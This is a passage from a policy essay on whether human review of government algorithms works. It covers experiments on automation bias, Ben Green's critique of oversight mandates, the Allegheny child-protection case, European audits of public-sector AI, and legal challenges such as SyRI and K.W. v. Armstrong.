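Selective adherence can produce unequal results even if the software makes the same number of mistakes for each group. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 claims from native-born applicants and 20 from migrants. Officials doubt the flags on native-born applicants and cancel 10 of them, but find the flags on migrants plausible and cancel only 4. Ten native-born applicants and 16 migrants then face an investigation they did not deserve, and a test of the software alone would not reveal the difference.

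Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both problems in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a fictional personnel decision about school teachers. The researchers gave them a prediction that conflicted with other information, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first experiment had 605 participants and the second 904. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

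People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, but they may defer too readily to both. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but a single experiment after the scandal cannot show how they would have behaved before it, or how long the effect lasted.

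In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose among job or loan applicants. Some participants received advice from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI's advice, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Participants' own prejudices still affected their choices when the AI was fair.

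Kyra Wilson and colleagues found an even larger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time.

Human review also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point them out. This finding is directly relevant to the ration-card officials in Telangana, who had to give reasons for rejecting the software's result but not for accepting it. An agency that wants real checks should make accepting a result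 take as much effort as rejecting it.

These participants were not officials deciding real cases, and some of the tasks were very different from welfare or immigration work, but the broader literature has similar findings. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better when the people alone had outperformed the AI. Human review is therefore most promising when officials know something the software does not, such as an illness that an Estonian jobseeker has mentioned to an adviser.

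### Can a rule on human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising which of a system's predictions are wrong, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs off on decisions, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of the people who bought the software.

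Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or a democratic body on its behalf, would then review the case and could reject it. He would keep officials involved in decisions but objects to treating their presence as proof of safety.

The strongest evidence that officials can do more than sign off on a tool's recommendations comes from real child protection work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible neglect or abuse see a risk score for the family. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had warned them. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same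 office over four years and found that if staff had always followed the tool, they would have referred Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap in their actual decisions was 9 points, though a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right.

Allegheny's staff could consult other information about each family and were free to depart from the score. Many officials can do neither, so the case supports well-designed oversight but gives little support to a rule that merely requires a person to be present. It is also compatible with Green's demand for evidence.

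Another objection is that an official can be valuable even without catching many errors, because applicants want someone to hear them and take responsibility. Italian law rests partly on this idea. It is a good reason to keep an official, but it does not show that the official will notice a faulty model. Green's alternative also has a weakness, since democratic approval does not guarantee scrutiny. The Dutch parliament, for example, gave SyRI its legal basis. Green's first step, requiring evidence before approval, would probably have done more good in that case.

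Agencies could cheaply test whether human review works by mixing a few files with known errors into reviewers' normal workload. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the safeguard works reasonably well, but if they catch only three, the agency should stop describing their signature as a control.

### What auditors have examined

Audit offices can enter an agency and demand its records, which researchers usually cannot do. The largest joint effort on AI is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the association of Europe's national audit offices. Twelve offices took part, from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. They worked from May 2024 to December 2025 under Israel's lead and used more than 92 shared questions on nine topics, including budgets, security, staff and government projects.

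Every country reported a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All lacked AI experts and relied on outside companies for cloud computing. Many reported higher productivity, but the auditors found that governments did not consistently monitor results and measured efficiency more than service quality, model performance or risk. The auditors concluded that governments were introducing AI faster than they could prove its effects. Some auditors could not get answers to every question.

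The audit examined how well governments had prepared, so it cannot show whether a particular benefits model treats people correctly. The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to testing this in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms that public bodies were already using. Six failed its basic requirements in areas such as responsibility, data, privacy and security. Nine algorithms do not represent the whole Dutch administration, but six failures are enough to justify more such audits.

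Such audits need staff who can examine a model, and every country in the joint audit had too few of them. Audits also depend on agencies acting on the findings, and the US Department of Homeland Security was slow to do so after the audit of its AI list.

### When courts and ombudsmen can help

To challenge an automated decision in court, a person must first know that the decision was made and that software contributed to it. Someone who receives a refusal letter knows at least that there was a decision. People who are flagged as a risk, lose their place in a queue or are passed over for an offer may never learn of it, so they cannot contest it. Courts therefore see more cases about refusals and debts than about the software that selects whom officials look at.

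The second condition is standing, the right to bring the case. If only people who can prove their own loss may sue, many of those harmed by a secret system cannot. The Dutch groups that challenged SyRI could contest the legislation itself, without having to find someone the software had flagged. The activist Masood could sue on behalf of families in Telangana who could not have afforded to do so themselves.

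A third factor in court review is access to the system. A judge who cannot see how software reached a result can still help by deciding which side the secrecy should count against. The courts in the SyRI and Glukhin cases both held it against the state. Otherwise, a court has to order disclosure, if necessary to the judge alone, as the EU's highest court allows for trade secrets.

Finally, a remedy needs to reach everyone in the same position. Robodebt, for example, continued for about two years after tribunal members began cancelling individual debts.

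In the American case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the way Idaho set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities violated their right to due process. The state had begun using a formula to set the budgets, and many people received letters cutting their support. The state called the formula a trade secret, but the judge ordered it to disclose the method, and experts found that officials had discarded much of the data they built it on. The class action covered about 4,000 people.

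Governments can avoid such a ruling by conceding first. Australia conceded Deanna Amato's case, and in August 2020 the British Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality before a court could rule on it. Conceding may end a bad practice sooner than a judgment would, but applicants already refused then have no precedent to rely on, and other agencies have no clear limit.

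Ombudsmen are less constrained by rules on standing than courts are. One complaint can lead them to examine a whole scheme, and the complainant needs no lawyer. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice sent staff to sit in on jobseekers' appointments, which a court would be unlikely to do. However, ombudsmen's findings usually do not bind the government. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the recovery of childcare benefits more than three years before the government resigned over it. The Australian Ombudsman's report on aged care had faster political effects because parliament was already debating the tool.
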